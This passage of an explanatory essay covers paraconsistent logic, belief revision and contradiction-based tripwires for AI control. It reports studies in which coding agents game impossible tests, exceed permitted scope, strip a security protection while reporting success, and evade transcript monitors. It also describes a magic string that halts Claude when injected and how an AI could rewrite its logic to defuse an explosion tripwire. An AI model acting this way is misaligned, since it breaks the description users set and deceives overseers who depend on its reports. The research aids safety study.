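Dividing by h requires that h is not zero. Setting h to zero afterwards gives the right answer, 2x. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest describe this as "chunk and permeate". In one chunk of the theory, h is not zero, so the division is allowed. Only the result, 2x + h, passes to another chunk, where h is zero. Neither chunk contains a contradiction.

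### What a tolerant reasoner can no longer prove

Disjunctive syllogism, the step from "A or B" and "not-A" to B, is invalid in LP, though people use it all the time. If the keys are in the kitchen or the car, and they are not in the kitchen, then they are in the car. This inference is invalid in LP even if nobody has ever disagreed about the keys, because a valid inference has to work for every assignment of values, including those where "the keys are in the kitchen" is both true and false.

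LP also loses modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to B. In LP, as in classical logic, the simplest "if A then B" means "not-A or B". When A is b and B is f, A and the "if" statement are acceptable but B is not. So an assistant using LP can't conclude that Ada needs the car. Losing modus ponens also blocks Casper's derivation about green grass, which uses it as the last step. Relevant logics, which require premises and conclusion to have something to do with each other, add a different "if" that obeys the rule. Belnap's logic as TPTP presents it is jokingly described there as "Not very useful!" because it has no "if".

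Classical logic allows every inference that LP allows, and some that LP does not. A reasoner that switched to LP permanently would lose those additional inferences even when it met no contradictions.

Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, try to avoid most of this cost. They treat every statement as consistent until something shows otherwise. An adaptive logic has three parts: a basic set of rules that always apply, a list of "abnormalities" (usually contradictions) that it assumes absent, and a strategy for withdrawing conclusions when that assumption fails. The following example has the logical form of one in the Stanford Encyclopedia. The assistant has these entries:

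1. The car is out.
2. The car is not out, or Ada is at work.
3. Ada is not at work, or the dog is alone.
4. The dog is not alone.
5. The dog is alone, or Ben is at home.

The assistant concludes from lines 4 and 5 that Ben is at home, on the assumption that its entries imply no contradiction about the dog. It then infers from lines 1 and 2 that Ada is at work, and from this and line 3 that the dog is alone, which contradicts line 4. The assumption has failed, so the assistant withdraws its conclusion about Ben. It received no new information in the meantime and only worked out more of what its entries implied.

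This reasoner can conclude that the keys are in the car and keep that conclusion unless a contradiction turns up about whether they are in the kitchen. But in some adaptive logics, no procedure can always confirm in a finite number of steps that a provisional conclusion will survive. An AI that waited for this confirmation before acting might wait forever, so it needs a time limit, after which it acts on the conclusions it still has.

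### Tolerating a contradiction without believing it

Dialetheism, which Priest defends, is the view that some contradictions are true. A standard candidate is the liar sentence, which a dialetheist may accept as both true and not true. Dialetheism is much weaker than trivialism, the view that every statement is true, but a dialetheist normally needs a paraconsistent logic to keep dialetheism from leading to trivialism.

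Using a paraconsistent logic doesn't require accepting dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. The assistant's designers can program it to keep working when Ada and Ben disagree about the dentist, while being sure that one of them is wrong. People often associate LP with dialetheism because it lets contradictions take a value, b, that includes "true". But its users can read b as "the system has accepted reports both ways", much like Belnap's "both". Some philosophers argue that paraconsistency eventually leads to dialetheism, but an engineer can build a database without settling that question, even if those philosophers are right about the liar paradox.

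### Why not just fix the premises?

A classical logician can object that weakening the logic leaves the underlying error in place. If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, so the sensible response is to find and remove it and keep the logic as it is. Alfred Tarski, in a passage that Carnielli and Marcos quote, doubted that a weaker logic would change anyone's attitude to an inconsistent theory. He thought people reject such a theory because they know it must contain falsehoods, and would still reject it even if it no longer implied everything.

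Carnielli and Marcos reply that an inconsistent theory need not contain anything merely false, since logicians can construct models in which some contradictory statements are true together. They compare this with geometry, where mathematicians took more than two thousand years to accept models in which a line has no parallel through a given point, or infinitely many. Their reply seems unlikely to convince anyone about ordinary matters of fact, such as when to visit the dentist, and Tarski's premise looks right for those.

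A better reply accepts that premise. Someone can know that a collection contains a falsehood without knowing which statement to remove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives the example of David Hume, who wrote in 1740 that he knew neither how to correct his former opinions nor how to make them consistent. The logicians Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings point out that telling Hume that some of his opinions were wrong would not have helped, because that was what troubled him. He still had to think in the meantime. The assistant is in the same position until somebody phones the dentist. It can't correct the calendar, but it can still say when the plumber is coming.

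Hidden contradictions, the ones that worried Turing, strengthen the reply. An operator can't repair a contradiction that nobody has found, and no general procedure finds them all. Even a system that is good at giving up beliefs once it notices a conflict can still use a logic that limits the damage until then. A designer can combine this kind of containment with repair.

### What is left of a tripwire that relies on explosion

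Such a tripwire works only if the system applies both rules about "or" to everything it has stored and never separates conflicting statements. Some classical theorem provers work this way, and an AI system that relies on one shares the weakness. But a designer can remove the weakness by dropping one of the rules or dividing up the stored statements. The truth tables for LP would take only a few lines of code, and an AI that can rewrite its own reasoning could add them itself.

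Designers also have good reasons to contain contradictions that are unrelated to AI control. If an assistant could infer anything from a contradiction, two users' disagreement about a dentist appointment could lead it to report a fire, and few people would buy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists work applying paraconsistent logics to robotics, engineering and medical diagnosis, where conflicting readings and opinions are routine. Customers would complain about a system that shut down whenever its data conflicted long before anyone needed that shutdown to stop a dangerous system.

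Some inputs would still cause explosion. Every small model of da Costa's logic that Alama found contained at least one statement that entails everything. An example in plain English is "Every statement is true." But it would be hard to get a reasoner to accept that statement. Ada's and Ben's reports get into the calendar because each is believable by itself, whereas an assistant has no ordinary reason to believe that every statement is true.

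Contradictions could also do limited damage to a system that keeps them from spreading. If an attacker plants a contradiction about whether the dog is alone, an adaptive reasoner can no longer conclude that Ben is at home. If the attacker denies twenty separate statements, a cautious reasoner that works with consistent subsets can no longer rely on any of them, and may need a lot of computing time to work through the million subsets that result. But the attacker would have to know which statements mattered, and the system could still reason about everything else. It could also undo the damage by no longer trusting the source of the contradictions.

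Wittgenstein's point about the bridge applies here too. An attacker who can get a false statement into the system may do better with one that contradicts nothing already there. If Ben falsely reports that the plumber has cancelled, the assistant will detect the conflict with what Ada said, but it would have accepted his report if she had said nothing.

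## The case that contradictions get repaired: belief revision

A paraconsistent logic lets the assistant reason with Ada's and Ben's conflicting entries, but it doesn't determine which one to drop. Belief revision is the theory of how a set of beliefs should change when new information conflicts with it. It keeps classical logic, including explosion, and preserves consistency by removing old beliefs that would contradict the new one.

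The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, where a new law may clash with old ones, and Gärdenfors had been working on "if" sentences.

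AGM represents what a reasoner believes as a belief set, K, which contains everything that follows from its members. No real reasoner has worked out all of that. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it. Three operations change the set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the statement p and everything that then follows. It removes nothing, so adding a statement that contradicts K makes the set trivial.
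- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the set consistent.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations. With ¬p for "not p", it is

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept p, a system first stops believing that p is false and then adds p to its beliefs. The order matters because adding p first would cause explosion.

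Six basic postulates say what a rational revision must be like. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The reasoner ends up believing the new statement. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Nothing comes in except the new statement and what follows from it and the old beliefs. |
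| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If there is no conflict, just add the statement. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | A consistent input gives a consistent result. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates deal with inputs of the form "p and q". Roughly, revising by both at once should give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, provided that q doesn't conflict with the result of revising by p.

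### A black swan

Suppose a reasoner believes two things about a bird on a lake:

- Rule: all swans are white.
- Observation: this bird is a swan.

It follows that the bird is white, and therefore not black. Then the reasoner learns that the bird is black. By the Levi identity, it must stop believing "this bird is not black" before it adds the new belief. That statement follows from the rule and the observation together, so the reasoner must also give up at least one of them, but the postulates don't determine which.

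Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The reasoner gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. If one statement entails another, the second must rank at least as high as the first, because the reasoner can't give up the second and keep the first.

Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, gives a formula for computing the result. Keep every old belief that ranks strictly above the denial of the input, add the input, and take everything that follows:

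K * p = Cn({q : ¬p < q} ∪ {p}).

Here p is "this bird is black", so its denial is "this bird is not black". The reasoner's only grounds for the denial are the rule and the observation, and an argument is no stronger than its weakest premise, so the denial ranks level with the lower of the two. If the rule ranks above the observation, it also ranks above the denial, so the reasoner keeps the rule and gives up the observation, which is only level with the denial. The reasoner now believes that all swans are white and that this bird is black, so it concludes that the bird is not a swan.

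| Ranking | What survives | New conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule above observation | All swans are white | This bird is not a swan |
| Observation above rule | This bird is a swan | Not all swans are white |
| Level | Neither | None about swans |

All three results are consistent. The usual advice is to keep general laws over single facts, because laws explain more. Here that advice gives the first row, which is wrong if the lake is in Australia, where black swans are common. People don't reliably follow the advice. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports experiments, the first with 62 participants, in which people explained conflicts between everyday statements and often changed the rule, although dropping a fact would have lost less information.

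So the theory guarantees a consistent set of beliefs, but whether those beliefs are true depends largely on the ranking. In their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that the theory gives little guidance on where a ranking should come from.

The postulates also allow destructive repairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an operation that satisfies them but throws away every old belief whenever the input contradicts one. An assistant built this way would respond to Ben's message about the dentist by forgetting the plumber, the bins and Ada's name. One planted contradiction would wipe its memory, but the assistant would keep running. Later theorists added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the input, and proved that these conditions are compatible with AGM.

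### Two edge cases

Huber states the postulates for every belief set, including a trivial one, so they apply even when a reasoner's beliefs have already exploded. Suppose the assistant believes every statement, and then somebody tells it that the plumber is coming on Tuesday. That statement is consistent, so the assistant's revised beliefs must be consistent too.

The Levi identity shows why. The assistant first has to stop believing that the plumber is not coming. Because a contradiction entails every statement, including that one, the assistant can only do this by removing all the contradictions, so a single ordinary message is enough to end the explosion.

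However, the assistant doesn't get its old beliefs back. There is only one trivial belief set, the set of all statements, and it doesn't record which ones the assistant believed before. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "all distinctions have been lost". To recover, the assistant needs information from outside the set, such as a ranking that survived.

Most programs would have that information, because they store a belief base, which is a limited list of statements such as the entries people typed, and work out consequences only when needed. Two inconsistent bases can differ in every entry, even though the same statements follow from both. A program with a base can also reverse the order of the Levi identity, adding the new entry first and then removing something to restore consistency. Between those steps, the list contains both a statement and its denial, but this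 does no harm as long as the program restores consistency before drawing conclusions.

In the other edge case, somebody tells the assistant a contradiction, such as "The appointment is on Tuesday and it is not on Tuesday." If the assistant is perfectly rational by AGM's standards, Success requires it to believe this, and Closure requires it to believe everything that follows, which is every statement. Consistency doesn't prevent this because it applies only to consistent inputs.

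This looks like the breaking tripwire that Turchin and others wanted, but it has two weaknesses. First, the contradiction has to arrive as one input. If Ada says that the appointment is on Tuesday and Ben then says that it isn't, the assistant accepts each statement in turn and ends up believing Ben. One of the postulates for repeated revision that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997 says that a message that contradicts the previous one should leave the reasoner as if it had never received the previous one. Ada and Ben could repeat their statements indefinitely, and the assistant would have consistent beliefs after every message.

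The other weakness follows from the first edge case. The explosion lasts only until the next consistent input, so to stop the system for good, the attacker's sentence would have to be the last thing it ever learned. A robot with a camera receives new information many times a second.

### Revision that may reject its input

A designer can close the gap by dropping Success, the requirement that the reasoner believe whatever it is told. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the six postulates, and contradictions are only part of the reason. People often refuse to believe what they are told, and a reasoner that accepts every input would believe any lie.

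In Makinson's screened revision (1997), some beliefs form a protected core. If an input is consistent with the core, the reasoner revises its other beliefs in the usual way and keeps the core intact. Otherwise, it ignores the input. A contradiction is inconsistent with every core, even an empty one, so the reasoner always ignores it.

Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, generalised this idea. They divide statements into those the reasoner finds credible, which form a set C, and the rest:

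- If p is in C, then K ∘ p = K * p.
- If p is not in C, then K ∘ p = K.

Hansson and colleagues replace Success with a weaker postulate, by which the reasoner either believes the input or changes nothing. They also prove that, for a reasoner that starts out consistent, requiring C to contain no contradictions corresponds exactly to a stronger form of Consistency, in which the result is consistent whatever the input. They explain that AGM had a weaker form only because it gave Success priority.

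C can contain two claims without containing the claim that both are true. For example, the assistant can find Ada's entry credible and Ben's entry credible without finding it credible that both are right.

If a system rejects inputs that conflict with its core beliefs, no message can correct a core belief that is false, not even one from the people responsible for the system. But a designer who only wants protection against contradictions can let C contain every consistent statement, so that the system accepts any consistent correction. This small change blocks the only kind of input that makes an AGM reasoner's beliefs trivial, provided that the reasoner can recognise a contradiction.

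### Truth maintenance

Programmers were repairing contradictions before the theory existed. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) is a program that records the reasons for each belief. In the swan example, it would record that "this bird is white" rests on the rule and the observation. When another program reports a contradiction, Doyle's system traces the records back to the assumptions responsible and withdraws one of them. It then withdraws any belief that depended on that assumption and has no other support.

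Without the last condition, the assistant would drop many beliefs it still has reason to hold. Suppose it believes that Ben is at home because his car is outside and also because his phone is on the home network. If the car turns out to belong to a neighbour, the assistant keeps the belief, because the phone still supports it.

Doyle's system works with one consistent set of assumptions at a time. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system (1986) keeps track of many sets at once, and labels each statement with the assumptions it needs. It records any set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction as a "nogood" and never relies on that set again. This is how it would handle the proof that the house is on fire:

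| Statement | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The appointment is on Tuesday. | Ada's entry is right |
| The appointment is not on Tuesday. | Ben's entry is right |
| The appointment is on Tuesday, or the house is on fire. | Ada's entry is right |
| The house is on fire. | Both entries are right |

The first two lines contradict each other, so "both entries are right" is a nogood. The system deletes it from the labels, and "the house is on fire" has no support left. Every step of the proof is still valid in classical logic, but the system ignores the conclusion because the assumptions behind it are inconsistent. The effect is much like reasoning from consistent subsets, a paraconsistent method, except that the program also records which entries clash.

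A nogood also saves work, because once the system has recorded that two assumptions clash, it can rule out every larger set that contains both without checking each one. But Doyle's program and de Kleer's both rely on another program to find the contradictions, and finding them can take a very long time.

### What checking costs

The simplest way to test a set of statements for consistency is to try every combination of true and false. Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good software avoids trying most of them, but every known method takes exponentially long on some inputs.

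Revision has the same problem, since a reasoner must know whether an input conflicts with its beliefs before it can repair them. Almeida and Casals report that AGM's operations are co-NP-complete in the worst case. They are therefore about as hard as showing that a set of statements cannot all be true, and exact revision is infeasible for large applications.

To exploit this, an attacker would need a contradiction that is hard to find. Suppose the attacker tells a system that 21 pigeons are sitting in 20 holes and that no two share a hole. A person who counts sees the problem immediately. But the attacker can spell out the same claim using a separate yes-or-no statement for each pigeon in each hole, 420 in all. It then takes 21 rules to state that each pigeon is in some hole, and 4,200 to state that no two pigeons are in the same hole. No single rule looks suspicious. Armin Haken proved in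 1985 that when resolution, a proof method many automated reasoners use, is applied to this kind of contradiction, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of holes.

A system that had to complete the check before doing anything else could get stuck here. In practice, this would be the same problem as the liar program's endless computation, and the same counter would fix it. The designer only has to decide what the system does when time runs out. It can reject any input it hasn't finished checking, which means losing some complicated truths, or it can accept the input provisionally and make repairs if a contradiction turns up later. The survey also mentions "anytime" algorithms, which have a usable answer ready whenever they are interrupted and improve it if they are given more time.

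Because checking for contradictions takes time, an attacker can waste a system's time, up to a limit that the designer sets for each message. Designers need such limits for ordinary work anyway. Many such messages could still be a serious nuisance, as when attackers flood a website, until the system stopped accepting messages from that source.

### Do language models revise their beliefs rationally?

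A language model has no belief set to apply the Levi identity to. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) cautions that such models may not have coherent, revisable beliefs at all. Researchers therefore treat a model's answers as its beliefs. They give it some information, ask a question, change the information and ask again. Wilie and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 models this way and found that those good at changing their answers often did worse when no change was needed.

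The test closest to AGM is *AGM-Bench*, which has 2,400 artificial scenarios based on the postulates. The seven models it tested mostly satisfied Success and Consistency, meaning that they accepted the new information and did not contradict themselves. By these two postulates, conflicting input did not break them. But they regularly violated Inclusion and also changed beliefs unrelated to the new information. Under repeated revision, they kept beliefs they should have withdrawn and withdrew others they should have kept. The reasoning models, which included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (both from early 2025), did better on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

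In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether models, like Doyle's system, notice that a belief has other support. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. For example, A might score 7, B 9 and C 5, with B having priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score.

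Ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) all got the first question right. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 46.7% when the answer should have stayed the same and 93.1% when it should have changed. Many models seem to treat the loss of one reason as the loss of the conclusion. Some written explanations excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. Asking for a short explanation before the answer raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, with an average gain of 3.2 percentage points over four tasks. (Withdrawing a statement is contraction, and is easier on a reasoner than a contradiction, since nobody has asserted the opposite.)

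Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, found nearly the reverse. He gave small models a logic problem, changed one premise and asked the question again. Qwen3-1.7B answered 20 of 30 problems correctly before the change and 14 after it. When its first answer was right but the change required a different one, it repeated the old answer 60% of the time. It coped well with a new premise that supported the conclusion, but failed every time a premise was removed or a new fact defeated the conclusion. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" after every change. The best model, Phi-4-mini, fell from 19 correct out of 20 to 17. With so few problems, the exact percentages mean little, but repeating an old answer and always answering "uncertain" are plainly different faults. Wording may explain the contrast with Park and colleagues, who explicitly told their models to withdraw something. That instruction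 could itself suggest that the answer should change.

Larger models sometimes reject the input. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tried to manipulate models in conversation, for instance into agreeing that the Earth is flat. When pushed into a contradiction between a fact and a planted premise, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 consistently distinguished between adopting the premise and changing what they believed. The models could follow the argument without accepting its conclusion, which is closer to credibility-limited revision than to AGM.

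Models can still lose track of evidence. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of possible rules about triples of numbers and asked which rules remained possible as examples came in. If 3, 8, 1 breaks the hidden rule, the rule can't be "the sum is greater than ten". If the researchers later correct themselves and say that the triple fits, that rule becomes possible again and "the numbers go up" is ruled out. A program computes the right answer at every turn. On 135 puzzles with irrelevant remarks mixed in, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%.

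Xu and colleagues then trained two smaller models on such puzzles, rewarding each answer by how closely it matched the program's. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B failed to update correctly after a correction in 60% of cases, where a case counted as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. Instructions to keep careful track of the evidence raised the failure rate to 69%, while training lowered it from 60% to 8%. The same training, which used only number puzzles, also reduced failures after corrections in a task about faulty electrical circuits, from 62.7% to 21.4%.

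## The case for using a contradiction as a signal

A system that can contain or repair a contradiction will keep running when it meets one, but people can still watch how it responds. Suppose Ada tells the household assistant never to confirm a booking while two entries clash. She then deliberately enters two different times for the same appointment. If the assistant picks a time and confirms it, Ada has learned that it will break a rule to finish a job, and she can unplug it. This test doesn't require the contradiction to harm the assistant's reasoning, so it works equally well on an assistant that uses a paraconsistent logic.

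This is a signalling tripwire, so Ada also needs an off switch that the assistant can't block.

Most evidence about such signals comes from programming, where a computer can check the work automatically. The systems involved are agents, language models that can take actions such as editing files and running programs.

### Tests that a correct program must fail

Programmers check their code with unit tests, which run it on a chosen input and compare the output with an expected value. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered such tests so that no correct program could pass them. They drew their tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, where an agent must repair a fault in a real software project with many files.

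Suppose the task description asks for a function f that doubles a number. The researchers made two impossible versions of each task:

| Version | What the tests require |
|---|---|
| Original | f(2) is 4 |
| One-off | f(2) is 5 |
| Conflicting | f(2) is 4, and f(2) is 5 |

In the one-off version, a test contradicts the description, and in the conflicting version the tests also contradict each other. The agents had instructions to give the description priority, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain the fault if they found a faulty test.

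A program that passes the one-off tests returns 5 where the description requires 4, and no program that follows the description can pass both of the conflicting tests. Any pass therefore proves that the program violates the description, without anyone having to guess the agent's motives. On ordinary tasks, a pass could mean that the agent solved the problem or found a way around the tests, and someone has to read the code carefully to tell which.

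This proof depends on whether the altered tests, which a language model wrote, are impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the project's own repair and on the unrepaired code, and removed the task if either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. They could not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in the same way because they had no standard solutions for them.

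GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. More capable models generally passed more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These results are also evidence against breaking tripwires. In more than half of the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 carried on despite openly contradictory tests until it had a program that passed them.

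Pass rates on the smaller LiveCodeBench problems depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting problems under loose instructions, but only 1% when told to stop at a faulty test. On SWE-bench, a similar change in instructions lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%.

A failure is harder to interpret than a pass, because the agent may have followed the description, missed the conflict, or tried unsuccessfully to get round the tests. An operator therefore learns much less from seeing no violation than from seeing one.

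### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 81% on SWE-bench. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three recent Claude models the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems, and *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

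| Model | Impossible tasks | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own | 45.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench | 1.7% |

The tasks and instructions differ, so only rows with the same kind of task are comparable. In Ghosh's study, the rate no longer rose with ability. Opus 5.5 is stronger than Sonnet 5.5 but violated the description far less often. None of the three models passed any conflicting tasks. All of Sonnet's passes came from one-off tasks, of which it passed 43%.

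An instruction not to cheat lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0%. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to cheat (31.6%) than with neutral instructions (24.0%).

OpenAI measures something slightly different, which is whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement has not been steady, because OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks.

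### Giving the agent a way to stop

In the main ImpossibleBench experiments, an agent that objected to a test could not end the task. The software reported that the tests had failed and prompted the agent to continue. Zhong and colleagues then let an agent that found an error in the task submit a set phrase asking for human help, which ended the run immediately.

GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option did little harm to the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. Repeated attempts explain only a small part of the original problem, because allowing several submissions instead of one had raised the average rate across models only from 33% to 38%.

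This is a complete signalling tripwire. It worked because GPT-5 and o3 used the option, so it suits a system that takes shortcuts when it has no better choice. A system determined to avoid being stopped would not submit the phrase, but if the operator had planted the contradiction, passing would still expose it.

Operators can also ask the agent afterwards what it did. Ghosh asked for a final report after each of 55 violations, and in all 55 reports the agent admitted what it had done. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 violations before being asked. A second language model that read only the final reports identified every case.

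This takes few resources and worked perfectly, but the problems were small and the reports were honest. Zhong and colleagues had language models read full transcripts of violations instead. The monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, caught 86–89% of violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Some of the transcripts they missed contained a plausible excuse, which the monitor had accepted. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, an operator who planted the contradiction doesn't need a monitor to interpret a pass.

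### Proving the conflict before the agent starts

In ordinary work, nobody plants the contradictions, so nobody knows in advance where they are. Missing one can cause harm. Biyani and Dvijotham describe an agent that encountered a faulty test and delivered code without a security protection that the description had told it to keep. It then reported that all tests had passed.

Their program, SpecGuard, looks for such conflicts before an agent begins. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and works in four stages:

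1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a small Lean program.
2. Another copy of the model translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
3. A third copy connects the two, so that Lean can run the program on the inputs that the tests use.
4. If the program's output differs from what a test requires, Lean checks a proof that the two conflict.

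In symbols, the proof establishes

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Tests(f)),

which means that no program f satisfies both the formal description and the formal tests. The model in the first stage must not see the tests, because it might copy a faulty requirement into its version of the description.

One SWE-bench task concerns Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The description says years should have four digits, with leading zeros if necessary, so the year 1 becomes 0001. An altered test requires 001. SpecGuard's Lean program produces 0001, and Lean proves the contradiction by comparing the two values.

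SpecGuard mostly avoids the exponentially long proofs in the pigeon example because its formal description is a program that gives a definite output for each test. Lean only has to run the program and compare the results. The hard part is translating the description and tests correctly.

Biyani and Dvijotham compared SpecGuard with a simpler method that has a model inspect the project five times and takes the majority verdict. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

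| Result | SpecGuard | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Found it and proved it in Lean | 51.1% | – |
| Wrongly reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Gave no verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
| Reported a conflict in an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard and the majority verdict find similar numbers of conflicts. SpecGuard's main advantage is that it usually gives no verdict when it fails, whereas the majority verdict wrongly clears the task. With Claude Fable 5 instead of GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts and proved 49.6%.

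A Lean proof is only as reliable as the translation of the task into Lean. If a model misreads the description, Lean can correctly prove that the tests conflict with a requirement the description doesn't contain. An expert examined 60 of the proofs and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. One proof never used the test's requirement, so it would have succeeded whatever the test required. The task did contain a conflict, but the proof gave no evidence of it.

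### When a claim and its denial both fail

Explosion can help a system find a contradiction among its premises. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate problems into a formal language and send them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true. To find out whether the premises settle a claim, the model uses Z3 to check whether the premises can be true together with the claim, and whether they can be true together with its denial.

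| Premises with the claim | Premises with its denial | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Impossible | The claim follows |
| Impossible | Possible | The denial follows |
| Possible | Possible | The premises leave it open |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |

The last row uses explosion to detect a contradiction. If Ada's and Ben's entries about the dentist are both among the premises, Z3 will report both that the house cannot be on fire and that it cannot be *not* on fire. An assistant that asked only one question would draw a false conclusion about the house. Asking both shows that something is wrong with the calendar, although not which entry to remove.

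One problem asks whether an animal called Rockie is a turtle. The premises imply that Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, but they don't say that a rabbit can't also be a turtle, so the expected answer is "uncertain". Before training, the model assumed that Rockie couldn't be both and answered "false". The trained model also added assumptions like this, but then found that both the claim and its denial were impossible. It checked its premises, found that they had become inconsistent, removed the additions and answered "uncertain". In another problem, the twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people already contained a contradiction, which the trained model found in the same way and reported.

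Ganguly and colleagues tested their models on 7,254 problems from 37 collections. Training raised the smallest model's accuracy from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it answered correctly on all four attempts from 64.1% to 91.7%. These figures measure reasoning in general and do not establish how reliably the model notices inconsistent premises. The researchers illustrate the double check with those two transcripts but do not count how often the model uses it.

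### A stop that needed no contradiction

Turchin's informational bombs included a string of characters that would trigger a switch in an AI's code. Claude models had something similar until 2026. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic's safety filters can cut off a reply halfway through without any message to the user. Developers who build on Claude need to check that their software copes with these interruptions, so Anthropic published a test string that made Claude stop every time, which saved them from having to write a forbidden request.

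The string could also stop Claude when it appeared in a web page, a document or the output of another program. Anyone who could add text to Claude's input could therefore stop it. If a product saved the conversation and sent it back with each new request, every later request failed until somebody removed the string.

Some people wanted that effect. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, put the string on every page of the blog. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of the pages, the service paused the chat. One reader predicted that Anthropic would find out within about two days and change the system. According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed it by May 2026, and the string no longer worked.

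The string contained no contradiction and gave Claude nothing to reason about. It worked because Anthropic had built a stop mechanism and set those characters to trigger it. The string would have stopped a more intelligent model just as reliably, but nobody can guarantee that a paradox would.

The string had practical weaknesses. A malicious user could use it to stop an automated system that was checking for rule violations. Anyone running Claude could also delete it from incoming text before the model read it, and Frichette recommended this to legitimate developers as a defence. The string also worked only as long as Anthropic supported it. A signalling tripwire is safer if the operator controls the stop than if any text can activate it.

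### Innocent conflicts

Real projects contain contradictions that nobody planted. Ghosh found one in the unaltered LiveCodeBench tasks, where a test contradicted its description. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 more from recent projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine of them and proved eight of those nine. It wrongly found no conflict in one and gave no verdict on the other twelve.

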